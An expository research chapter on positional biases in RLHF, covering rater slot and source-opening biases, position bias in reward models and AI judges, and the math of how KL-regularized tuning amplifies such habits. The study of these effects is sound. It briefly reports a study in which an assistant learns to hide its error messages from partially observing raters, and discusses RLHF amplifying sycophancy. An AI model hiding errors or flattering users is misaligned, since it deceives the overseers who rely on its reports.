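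Raters favored the second response more often when the choice was close. It received 56 percent of the preferences in pairs where raters found one response only slightly better, and 52 percent in pairs where the preference was stronger. If better models had written the second responses, their lead should have been at least as large among the strong preferences. The pattern is what we'd expect if position sometimes decides a near-tie. But near-ties in a forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because the second response led by about as much when the same project had people score each response separately for helpfulness, with equal scores allowed.

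Position can have a much larger effect when the options are otherwise identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

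Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a poor way to look for slot bias. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people compared pairs of AI responses. On four of their 20 trials, the page that asked for a justification showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They pointed out only 9 percent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so some people may have remembered it without noticing or reporting the swap. The experiment shows that people can give a plausible explanation for a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary.

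In the gaze study, people who saw one response at a time and compared it with the previous one preferred the current response 70 percent of the time. This looks like slot bias but probably has other causes, since the two responses answered different questions and the later question was often a follow-up. People may have preferred the later answer because it was more specific to what they wanted to know, or because they no longer remembered the earlier one well.

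### What the rater saw before

Raters usually judge many items in a row, and earlier items can affect later judgements. This effect of task order is separate from the effect of slot position, which is a response's place within a single task.

Jacob Beck and colleagues found in 2024 that people labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language gave different answers depending on the order in which they saw the tweets. In a 2022 experiment, they found that the order of the questions also matters. People who answered the hate speech question first labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech, compared with 39.3 percent for those who answered the offensive language question first.

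In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reports that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to signs of objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is only one person's account, but the contrast effect it describes is plausible.

Such effects should matter less when raters compare two responses than when they score one. If a run of excellent responses makes a rater stricter, the rater will judge both responses in the next pair more harshly, and the better one can still win. But two responses on the same screen can also affect each other's ratings. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which had people score several translations at once, found that a translation's score fell by an average of 0.5 points when a translation from a stronger system appeared beside it. Typical scores were around 80, and the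 paper describes the practical effect of this and other biases, including position on the screen, as negligible.

Randomizing the order for each rater keeps these effects from consistently favouring the same items. The effects still influence individual judgements, so some of the disagreement between raters may come from what each rater saw earlier.

### Do raters read the source?

A rater can read two summaries in full and still know little about the article they summarize. PreferRead provides only limited evidence about how much of a long source text raters read. Its raters read slightly more of the prompt than of the responses, but the longest prompt had 231 words, and most were questions or short conversations. Raters may read very differently when a prompt contains a ten-page report.

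Hosking and colleagues provide indirect evidence that raters miss conflicts with the source. They asked crowdworkers whether responses misrepresented information in the request, then carefully checked a subset themselves. The tasks included product descriptions, how-to questions, and summaries of news articles, where the request contained the whole article. For responses written with ordinary instructions, crowdworkers marked 5.0 percent as inconsistent with the request, while the researchers marked 15.2 percent.

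The researchers' figure comes from about 60 responses, roughly nine of them inconsistent, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. The results also combine all three tasks and don't show where in the request the missed information was. Crowdworkers may have read the whole article and missed a conflict, or never reached the relevant passage.

Tone also seemed to affect how crowdworkers checked the responses. When Hosking and colleagues told the models to write assertively, the crowdworkers marked only 2.6 percent of responses as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 19.3 percent. A confident summary may give raters less reason to go back to the source, although the researchers didn't record what the raters read.

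Ordinary attention checks would not catch this problem. The crowdworkers gave the deliberately mismatched responses lower scores more than 97 percent of the time, which shows that most were paying some attention. But a rater who has read only the headline and first paragraph of an article about a swimming pool can tell that a summary about football belongs to a different article.

Conflicts with the source also affected overall quality scores less than some more obvious faults did. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the responses by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller effects. Some of those raters may have noticed the inconsistencies and not cared much, so the small effect alone isn't evidence that they didn't read everything.

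People who do read an article can still favour its opening for good reasons. When annotators chose important sentences for Kryściński and colleagues, they took most of them from the first third of each article, but news writers put important information there, so those choices don't establish a bias. To test for one, researchers could show some raters the first Tarnford version and others the second, then ask both groups to choose between a summary about the pool closure and one about the heating bill. If raters chose the closure summary less often when the closure came eighth, its position in the article would have affected their choice. Recording how far each rater read would help explain why.

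The effect may depend on whether the summary says something false or leaves something out. A rater can check a statement by searching the article for the relevant passage without reading the rest, but wouldn't know to search for something the summary omits. A rater who reads only the start of the second Tarnford version could confirm everything in the heating bill summary and never learn that the town is closing its pool.

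## Which positional biases pass from raters into reward models?

Randomizing the order in which raters see responses cancels most of the effect of any preference for the first one, because the reward model doesn't receive the order. It doesn't help when raters prefer summaries that draw on the opening of the source, because they favour the same summaries in either order. Reward models also have positional biases of their own, which can differ even between models trained with the same recipe.

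### A slot bonus in the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models usually learn from choices through the formula introduced earlier, in which response A beats response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, and σ is the logistic function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose raters give a bonus b to whichever response they see first. The chance that A wins becomes σ(r_A − r_B + b) when A comes first and σ(r_A − r_B − b) when it comes second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to AI judges, with a separate b for each judge. The table shows how often A wins when b is 0.5.

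| Reward gap in A's favour | A first | A second | Average of both orders | No slot bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 95.3% |

When the responses are equally good, the bonus shifts A's win rate by 12 points in opposite directions in the two orders, so the average stays at 50 percent. With a gap of 1, A wins 72.0 percent of the time instead of 73.1. A reward model trained on these choices will estimate the gap at about 0.94 instead of 1, but it still ranks A above B and learns no preference for either slot.

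*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much positional bias shrinks the estimated quality gap between two responses. Let D be the share of pairs of equally good responses in which a judge picks the first, minus the share in which it picks the second. When the responses are close in quality and each is equally likely to appear first, the estimated gap is about 1 − D² times the true one. For b = 0.5, D is 0.245 and the factor is 0.94. If a rater picks the second of two equally good responses 53 percent of the time, roughly the bias in HelpSteer2-Preference, the gap shrinks by less than half a percent. If a judge picks the first 90 percent of the time, the estimated gap is only 36 percent of the true one.

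The bias cancels out across many comparisons. A rater who sees a pair once, in one order, can still choose the worse response because of its position, and that label stays wrong. With enough data, such errors act as noise.

### When the order isn't random

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always puts the new model's response first. The two are equally good, but the new one wins 62.2 percent of the time because raters favor the first response. The reward model isn't given the order, so it learns to predict the wins from the text. If the new model uses more bullet points, the reward model can learn to score responses with more of them half a point higher.

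Those choices alone can't reveal the mistake, because a slot bonus of 0.5 with no difference in quality predicts exactly the same results as a quality difference of 0.5 with no bonus. Adding a third model would help, even if every pair still appeared in only one order. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, and raters see A before B, B before C, and A before C. With a slot bonus of 0.5, the first-shown model wins 62.2 percent of the time in each pairing. If quality differences alone produced these results, A's lead of 0.5 over B and B's lead of 0.5 over C would add up to 1, and A would beat C 73.1 percent of the time. A beats C only 62.2 percent of the time, which reveals the bonus. Cai and colleagues prove the general condition for separating the two effects, and showing some pair in both orders is the simplest way to meet it.

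Using each order equally often overall isn't enough. If the new model comes first for every summary and second for every coding question, it appears in each position half the time, but the reward model can learn to overrate its style in summaries and underrate it in code. In Liu and colleagues' account, balanced order protects against this only if it is balanced within each judge and each comparison. In one of their calculations, with b = 1, raters see the better response first in 40 percent of comparisons, and the estimated effect of quality falls to 53 percent of its true size. With balanced order, the estimate would be about 79 percent of the true size for responses close in quality.

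Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, put every correct answer in the first slot. This order doesn't affect a reward model that scores each response separately, but an AI judge that always picked the first response would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore randomized the order before testing their judges.

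### A bonus for using the source's opening

Now suppose that raters favour responses that draw on the opening of the source. Let q be the quality that a careful reader would assign, f the share of a response's content that comes from the opening, and c the size of the raters' bonus for it. The chance that they choose A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + c\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

Swapping the responses on the screen doesn't change this formula. In the second Tarnford version, suppose the pool closure summary is 1 point better than the heating bill summary, but hurried raters give the heating bill summary a bonus of 1.5 because they recognize its content from the first few sentences. They then choose the closure summary 37.8 percent of the time in either order. If they also have a slot bonus of 0.5, they choose it 50 percent of the time when it comes first and 26.9 percent when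 it comes second, for an average of 38.4 percent. Randomizing the order therefore removes nearly all of the slot effect but doesn't reduce the preference for the opening.

The reward q + cf reproduces the raters' choices perfectly, so training on those choices does not push a reward model toward q alone. The model receives the article as part of the prompt, so it can in principle detect where in the article a summary's content comes from. Adding more raters with the same habit would only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise.

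Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for AI judges that favour responses from their own model family. Take two model families, each with one candidate and one judge, and suppose both judges split their votes evenly. The candidates could be equally good and the judges unbiased, or one candidate could be better by a full point, with each judge's bias cancelling its lead. The votes would be the same either way. A judge from a third family could distinguish the two cases because it has no family bias towards either candidate. For the Tarnford summaries, raters who had read the whole article would play that role.

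An error's position is part of the response, so a reward model can learn to penalize errors differently depending on where they appear. Suppose raters read the first sentence of a response 95 percent of the time and the last 60 percent of the time, and an error lowers the response's score by 1 point when they notice it. Suppose also that raters who miss the error choose at random between the flawed response and an otherwise identical correct one. They would choose the correct response 72.0 percent of the time if the error is in the first sentence and 63.9 percent if it is in the last. The reward model would learn a penalty of 0.94 for the early error and 0.57 for the late one, although a careful reader would penalize them equally.

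These calculations show what a reward model would learn from raters who had these habits. None of the studies discussed here measures a bonus for source openings in a trained reward model. The studies that test reward models for positional bias find patterns that raters' habits don't obviously explain.

### Positional biases in trained reward models

In March 2026, *One Bias After Another* reported position bias in all five reward models it tested. The researchers put a question and four answer options in the prompt and had the reward model score a response for each option. They put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and recorded how often its response scored highest. The order of the options is part of the prompt, so the reward model receives it, unlike the layout of a rater's display.

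The paper summarizes the deviations across answer positions as 2 to 28 percent, and the table shows some of the detailed results. The first two columns of figures give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points. The last column gives the gap in accuracy between listing the correct option first and listing it last, when the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list.

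| Reward model | School maths, lettered list | General knowledge (MMLU), lettered list | School maths, options in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 |

Four of the five reward models favoured the first option over the last. The fifth, DeBERTa, which is older and much weaker, strongly favoured the last option. Bias was generally larger in maths than in general knowledge, and Skywork-Llama-8B, the strongest of the five on a standard benchmark, showed almost no positional bias on MMLU.

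The three Skywork models are the most informative, because they share a training pipeline but start from different language models. On maths questions with the options in a sentence, the gap is 24.3 points for the Llama version and 7.5 for the Qwen version of the same size. Since both were trained the same way, the difference more likely comes from the underlying language models than from raters' habits. Reward models are seldom trained on multiple-choice questions, though, so these tests may be a poor guide to how they score ordinary answers or summaries.

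Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested the effect of position within a response more directly. They took 100 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two versions of each response, one with a false statement or harmful content inserted and the other with a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same point. Placing the insertions throughout the responses gave 7,200 pairs. A reward model passes if it prefers the clean version.

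The test covered one reward model of each common type. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is a classifier, which reads a response and outputs a number. GPT-4o is a generative model, which writes its verdict as text. The classifier detected errors best when they were near the end of the response, and response length made little difference. GPT-4o detected errors better at the start or end than in the middle, and it got worse as responses grew longer.

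Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier focuses on the later part of its input because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same instruction and differ only after it. That would explain why it attends to the response more than to the instruction, but not why it would favor the end of the response over the start. The way classifiers compute their score may matter more. In the reward models that *One Bias After Another* examined, the score comes from the representation of the last token, and transformers tend to give recent tokens extra influence on that representation.

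Huang and colleagues' classifier caught late errors best, whereas a reward model that copied human raters would catch them worst if those raters skip the ends of responses. They tested only one classifier and didn't compare it with the people or models that labelled its training data. But the result shows that a reward model's positional bias has to be measured in the model itself rather than inferred from how people read.

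### Training on the first half of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models could learn almost as much from the beginnings of responses as from whole ones. They cut both responses in every training pair to the same fraction of their length, kept the original preference label, and trained a small reward model on the shortened pairs. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on RewardBench, which uses complete responses.

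| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

With only the first 40 or 50 percent of each response, accuracy was at most 2 points lower than with whole responses, and sometimes higher. Accuracy changed more within some categories. With half of each Skywork response, it fell from 80.7 to 73.2 percent on chat questions but rose from 70.4 to 77.7 percent on reasoning. Nearly all of RLHFlow's gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8 to 83.7 percent. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the individual scores are noisy, so the small gains from truncation don't mean much. The finding that truncation lowers accuracy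 very little is still robust, since it appears in four datasets. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88 percent with either whole or half responses, and still 70.5 percent with only the first tenth.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal of which response is better is concentrated near the beginning of the responses. In every dataset but SHP, language models wrote the responses from left to right, so a good or bad start might have determined the rest. They included SHP because people wrote its responses. The result held there too, so machine-written text can't be the whole explanation.

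If the first half of each response is enough to predict which one raters prefer, raters may be judging by the opening and giving little weight to the rest. The same result would appear if quality were similar throughout each response. A more capable writer is usually clearer and more accurate in every paragraph, so either half is enough to identify the better response. Openings could also be more informative for good reasons, since they often show whether the writer understood the question or refused to answer it.

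The experiment can't separate these explanations because Qi and colleagues kept only the beginnings of responses. One control would be to train on the last half of each response. If that worked about as well, quality would be similar throughout. If it worked much worse, the signal would be concentrated at the start, but either careless raters or informative openings could still be the reason. The last half would also be at a disadvantage because it can be hard to follow without the first.

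In a better test, researchers could write a strong and a weak version of each half of an answer, so that any opening fits any ending. Raters would choose between a strong opening with a weak ending and a weak opening with a strong ending. A second group, checked to make sure they read everything, would judge the same pairs. If ordinary raters chose the strong opening 80 percent of the time and careful readers only 50 percent, the ordinary raters would be overweighting openings. If both groups chose it 80 percent of the time, the opening would matter more than the ending.

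The classifier that was best at catching late errors in the needle test has the same name and version number as the Skywork dataset, so its developers probably trained it on those pairs. If so, a model trained on whole responses became most sensitive to the end, even though the first 40 percent of each response was enough to learn the dataset's preferences. How much information openings contain doesn't determine which part of a response a reward model will rely on.

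### AI models as raters

Many developers now use AI models as raters because they are cheaper than people. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the drawbacks. An AI judge usually receives both responses in one prompt, so it can learn to favour one position, unlike a classifier that scores responses one at a time.

Norman and colleagues measured this slot bias in 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026. They showed each pair of responses in both orders and calculated how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Newer and larger models generally had less bias, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4, which was off by 8.3 points while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini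 was off by 1.3.

A judge can be biased and still give very consistent answers. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had reliability scores above 0.95 out of 1. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent, so repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal slot bias.

The direction and size of the bias vary even for a single model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever came second in 794 of 908 order-dependent comparisons and whichever came first in only one, yet Norman and colleagues measured a bias of just 4.1 points for it on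 a general set of questions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight AI judges compared answers containing advertising, and most leaned towards the second version. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear lean in either of the test's two conditions.

Small changes to the prompt can also change a judge's position bias. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project reports that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61 percent of the time. Replacing the labels with neutral ones such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points. With one set of labels, telling the models to avoid position bias made them favour the second option by 5 points more. A developer who wants to correct for a judge's position bias would therefore need to measure it with their own prompt and kind of response, rather than rely on published figures.

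### How the options change the bias

A fixed slot bonus has the most effect when two responses are nearly equal. In the table at the start of this section, a bonus of 0.5 raises the first response's chances by 12 percentage points when the gap is zero, but by only 2 when the gap is 3. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a matching pattern in nine small AI judges that compared human and machine summaries of about 100 words. The more wording the two summaries shared, the more often a judge's choice depended on the order of the summaries. The larger judges in the group tended to pick the second summary, while the smaller ones tended to pick the first.

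The direction of the bias can also depend on the quality of the options. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models choose between job applicants' résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality levels and had the models compare options from the same level. All three models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but the level at which the preference switched differed between models. For résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option only at the top level, while Llama 3 8B did so at the top two. Yin and colleagues speculate that the models compare each option with an expectation learned in training, but they found no explanation that also covers choices among three options. The models are small and old, and the researchers chose closely matched options, so the effects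 are probably larger than in most preference data.

A biased judge can look fair if its bias changes direction. Suppose a judge has a slot bonus of 0.5 for good pairs and −0.5 for poor ones, and is given equal numbers of each. It picks the first response half the time overall, so a measure based on total wins, like the one Norman and colleagues used, would show no bias. Totals also hid bias in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is within the range of chance, but showed a significant slot bias on 24 of the 29 when each question was tested separately.

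### Is judging both orders enough?

The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and average the results. The average favours neither slot, even if the slot bias changes with quality, as long as the bias is the same in both orders of a given pair. But the measured gaps between responses still shrink. Liu and colleagues reanalysed about 65,000 verdicts from AI judges and compared averaging with a model that estimates each judge's slot bias. For the median judge in one dataset, averaging preserved 93 percent of the estimated sensitivity to quality. For Llama-4-Scout, it preserved only 54 percent.

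Strong slot bias also distorts the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose A is better than B by 1 point, B is better than C by 1 point, and the judge has a slot bonus of 2. Averaging the verdicts from both orders gives an estimated gap of 0.45 for each of those pairs and 1.05 for A against C. The two smaller gaps add up to only 0.90, so no set of three scores can fit all the results. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the slot bonus from the original verdicts instead of averaging them first.

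Slot bias can affect which model appears to be best. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, Liu and colleagues found that claude-v1 ranked above GPT-4 when they ignored slot bias. When they included a slot bonus for each judge, GPT-4 ranked first, as it did in human votes.

A judge with a strong enough bias gives no useful information when it answers each order once. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, another judge in Liu and colleagues' data, chose the first response more than 99 percent of the time, so averaging its answers over both orders makes almost every pair a tie. Yin and colleagues show that such ties can hide a real preference. In their example, a model scores option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It always picks the first option, but adding random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction makes B win 62.5 percent of the time across both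 orders.

Yin and colleagues tested this by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and repeating each comparison many times. With almost no randomness, the models chose the same position at least 98 percent of the time for every pair of colours. With more randomness, they showed a significant preference for one colour in 8 of 12 cases. Position had therefore sometimes overridden a preference rather than harmlessly breaking a tie. Repeated sampling takes more compute, and it recovers only the judge's own preference, which may be wrong.

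None of these methods corrects a bias towards particular parts of the source or the response. Asking GPT-4o to compare two long responses in both orders wouldn't help it notice an error in the middle of one of them, because the error is in the middle either way.

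## When does preference optimization strengthen, keep or weaken a positional habit?

Preference tuning strengthens a positional habit if responses with the habit score higher than responses without it, and weakens it if they score lower. If the scores are equal, the habit stays as common as it was. The size of the change depends on the score gap, the strength of the KL penalty, and how often the base policy already shows the habit. These results follow from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and they assume that training reaches that optimum.

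### From rewards to probabilities

For a single prompt, tuning looks for the response probabilities π(y) that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the objective given earlier, with the KL penalty written out. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one response can gain only what others lose. Adding a little probability to response y changes the total at a rate of

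$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right)$$

Under the best policy, this rate is the same for every response. Otherwise, moving some probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same argument with a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

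$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The ideal tuned policy therefore multiplies each response's base probability by e^(r/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. This form is called the Boltzmann distribution in physics. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered earlier work in control theory.

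Now take a yes-or-no habit, such as writing a summary from the opening of the source alone. Suppose that having the habit always adds D points to a response's reward, and that the two groups of responses otherwise have the same spread of rewards. Z cancels when comparing the groups, which leaves

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{D/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the habit's base rate and p* its rate after tuning. A base rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If D/β is 1, tuning multiplies the odds by 2.72 to give 0.302, which is a rate of 23 percent.

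| Base rate of the habit | D/β = −1 | D/β = 0 | D/β = 1 | D/β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 90% | 77% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Preference optimization can't create a habit that the base policy never has, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. It also can't weaken a habit that is always present, since there are no other responses to shift probability to. Real language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close enough that the habit's rate barely changes. With D/β at −1, a habit with a base rate of 99.9 percent falls only to 99.7 percent.

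### Habits that come in degrees

Many positional habits are a matter of degree. A summary might take 90 percent of its content from the opening, or 50 percent, or 10. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem that covers these too. They developed it to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the proof holds for any bounded measure g of a response's behaviour, so it also applies to position:

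$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β there means stronger tuning. The left side is the change in the average of g. The covariance on the right is positive if, under the base policy, responses with more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights e^(r/β).

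Suppose the base policy takes 90 percent of the content from the source's opening in half of its summaries, 50 percent in three out of ten, and 10 percent in the rest. The average is 62 percent. If the reward model gives the first group a bonus equal to β and the others nothing, tuning raises the average to 75 percent.

For a yes-or-no habit, the right side of the theorem becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of responses with and without the habit. This is zero when p is 0 or 1, so those rows of the table don't change.

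Weak tuning strengthens the habit if responses that show it have a higher average reward. Strong tuning can reverse this effect, because the exponential weighting strongly favors rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose the base policy summarizes the opening half the time and the whole article the other half. Summaries of the opening always score 1, while summaries of the whole article score 0 nine times in ten and 3 one time in ten. With weak tuning (β = 5), summaries of the opening rise to 53 percent because their average reward is higher. With strong tuning (β = 0.5), they fall to 15 percent because the few excellent summaries of the whole article receive most of the weight.

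Counting raters' votes can also lead to the wrong prediction about whether tuning strengthens or weakens the habit. Suppose 90 percent of the summaries of an article's opening beat a whole-article summary 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent contain a serious error and win 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose the opening summary in 54 percent of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than the whole-article summary's, so weak tuning reduces the habit.

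Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts whether sycophancy increases or decreases. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others. This supports the prediction, although selecting among finished responses is simpler than training a model.

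### Raters who favour, miss or notice

In the earlier Tarnford example, hurried raters scored the heating bill summary 0.5 points above the better pool closure summary. If the base policy writes each summary half the time and β is 0.5, then D/β is 1, and tuning raises the heating bill summary's share to 73 percent. Raters who read the whole article and notice the omission score the heating bill summary 1 point below the other, so D/β is −2 and the same training lowers its share to 12 percent.

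Raters who never check the middle of a document can't mark down a summary for leaving it out. This is realistic because de Langis and colleagues found that raters often chose between responses without finishing them, and a source document can be much longer than a response. Suppose the base policy omits the middle of a long report in 80 percent of its summaries, and raters score these the same as complete ones. The rate stays at 80 percent after tuning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that lowering β doesn't help here, because a reward gap of zero is still zero when divided by a smaller β.

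A gap of exactly zero is unlikely, though, because raters form beliefs about what they haven't read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what a model did, and prove that training then favours whatever looks best to them. In their main example, an assistant installing software learns to hide its error messages if the rater takes the absence of errors as a good sign. A rater who finds an unfamiliar fact in a summary could suspect that the model invented it, which would favour summaries of the opening. A more trusting rater might reward the extra detail without checking the middle of the text, which would weaken the habit but reward invented details just as much.

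AI raters may also check the middle of their input less well. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over five collections, was 61.7 percent when the most important documents were in the middle and about 63 percent when they were first or last. The difference was small and varied between collections.

Even when raters have no opinion about position, they may prefer whatever is typical of the base policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. If the reward contains a bonus of α times the logarithm of a response's base probability, the ideal policy becomes

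$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

where r_true is the reward without the bonus. Suppose a model chooses between just two equally good summaries, writing one about the opening 80 percent of the time and one about the whole article 20 percent of the time. If α equals β, tuning squares both probabilities before rescaling them, and the summary of the opening rises to 94 percent. Zhang and colleagues didn't test position, and they controlled only for correctness, so some of the preference they found may be for text that is easier to read. Still, a bias of this kind would strengthen a positional habit that already dominates the base policy.

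### When the habit goes with accuracy

Raters who don't favour a positional habit can also strengthen it if responses with the habit are better in some other way, because a preference label records which response is better but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that preference tuning can amplify a trait that accompanies quality, even though the judges did not favour the trait itself. The amplification disappeared once the trait was no longer linked to quality.

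Accuracy could link preference to position in summaries. Wan and colleagues usually found summaries less faithful to the middle of the input, so a model may make fewer errors when it mainly uses the opening than when it tries to cover everything. Copying may have a similar effect. *FEQA* (2020) reports that summarizers that copied whole sentences were largely faithful, while those that wrote their own made more errors the further they moved from the source's wording. Current models make fewer errors when they paraphrase than those older systems did, so this link has probably weakened. With very long inputs, GPT-4o was most faithful when the important documents came last, so rewarding accuracy could favour the end in those cases.

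How far this process can go depends on whether the reward model detects the errors themselves. Suppose the base policy writes opening summaries and whole-article summaries equally often. Errors appear in 10 percent of the opening summaries and 30 percent of the whole-article summaries, and an error lowers the score by 2 points. A reward model that detects every error gives all the correct summaries the same score, whichever part of the article they use. Strong tuning removes the incorrect summaries, leaving correct opening and whole-article summaries in a ratio of 90 to 70. The share of opening summaries therefore rises from 50 percent to at most about 56 percent.

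A reward model that can't detect errors can only use position to predict which summary raters will choose. In this example, raters choose the opening summary in 57.6 percent of mixed comparisons, so the model learns to give opening summaries a bonus of 0.31. With β at 0.1, this bonus raises the share of opening summaries to 96 percent. The raters cared only about errors in both cases, but the second reward model learned to prefer the opening instead of accuracy.

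### Why more raters may not help

Collecting more labels removes some errors, but not those that shift judgements in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain why in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper about raters whose judgement may shift under stressful working conditions. If a fraction f of the judgements shift by δ in the same direction, the average preference shifts by f times δ, however many judgements there are.

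A bias that is barely noticeable in the preference labels can have a large effect on the model when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose hurried raters make a fifth of the judgements and are 15 points more likely than other raters to choose a summary of the opening. Between two equally good summaries, raters as a whole then choose it 53 percent of the time instead of 50, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the model summarized the opening 10 percent of the time before tuning, that rate rises to only 12 percent when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.5, but to 27 percent when β is 0.1.

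Errors average out if they are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. With 1,000 such judgements of two equal summaries, chance typically moves the observed preference about 1.6 points away from 50 percent, and with 100,000 judgements, about 0.16 points. The lean of 3 points doesn't shrink with more judgements, even if the raters never influence one another, because each hurried rater separately makes the same kind of mistake.

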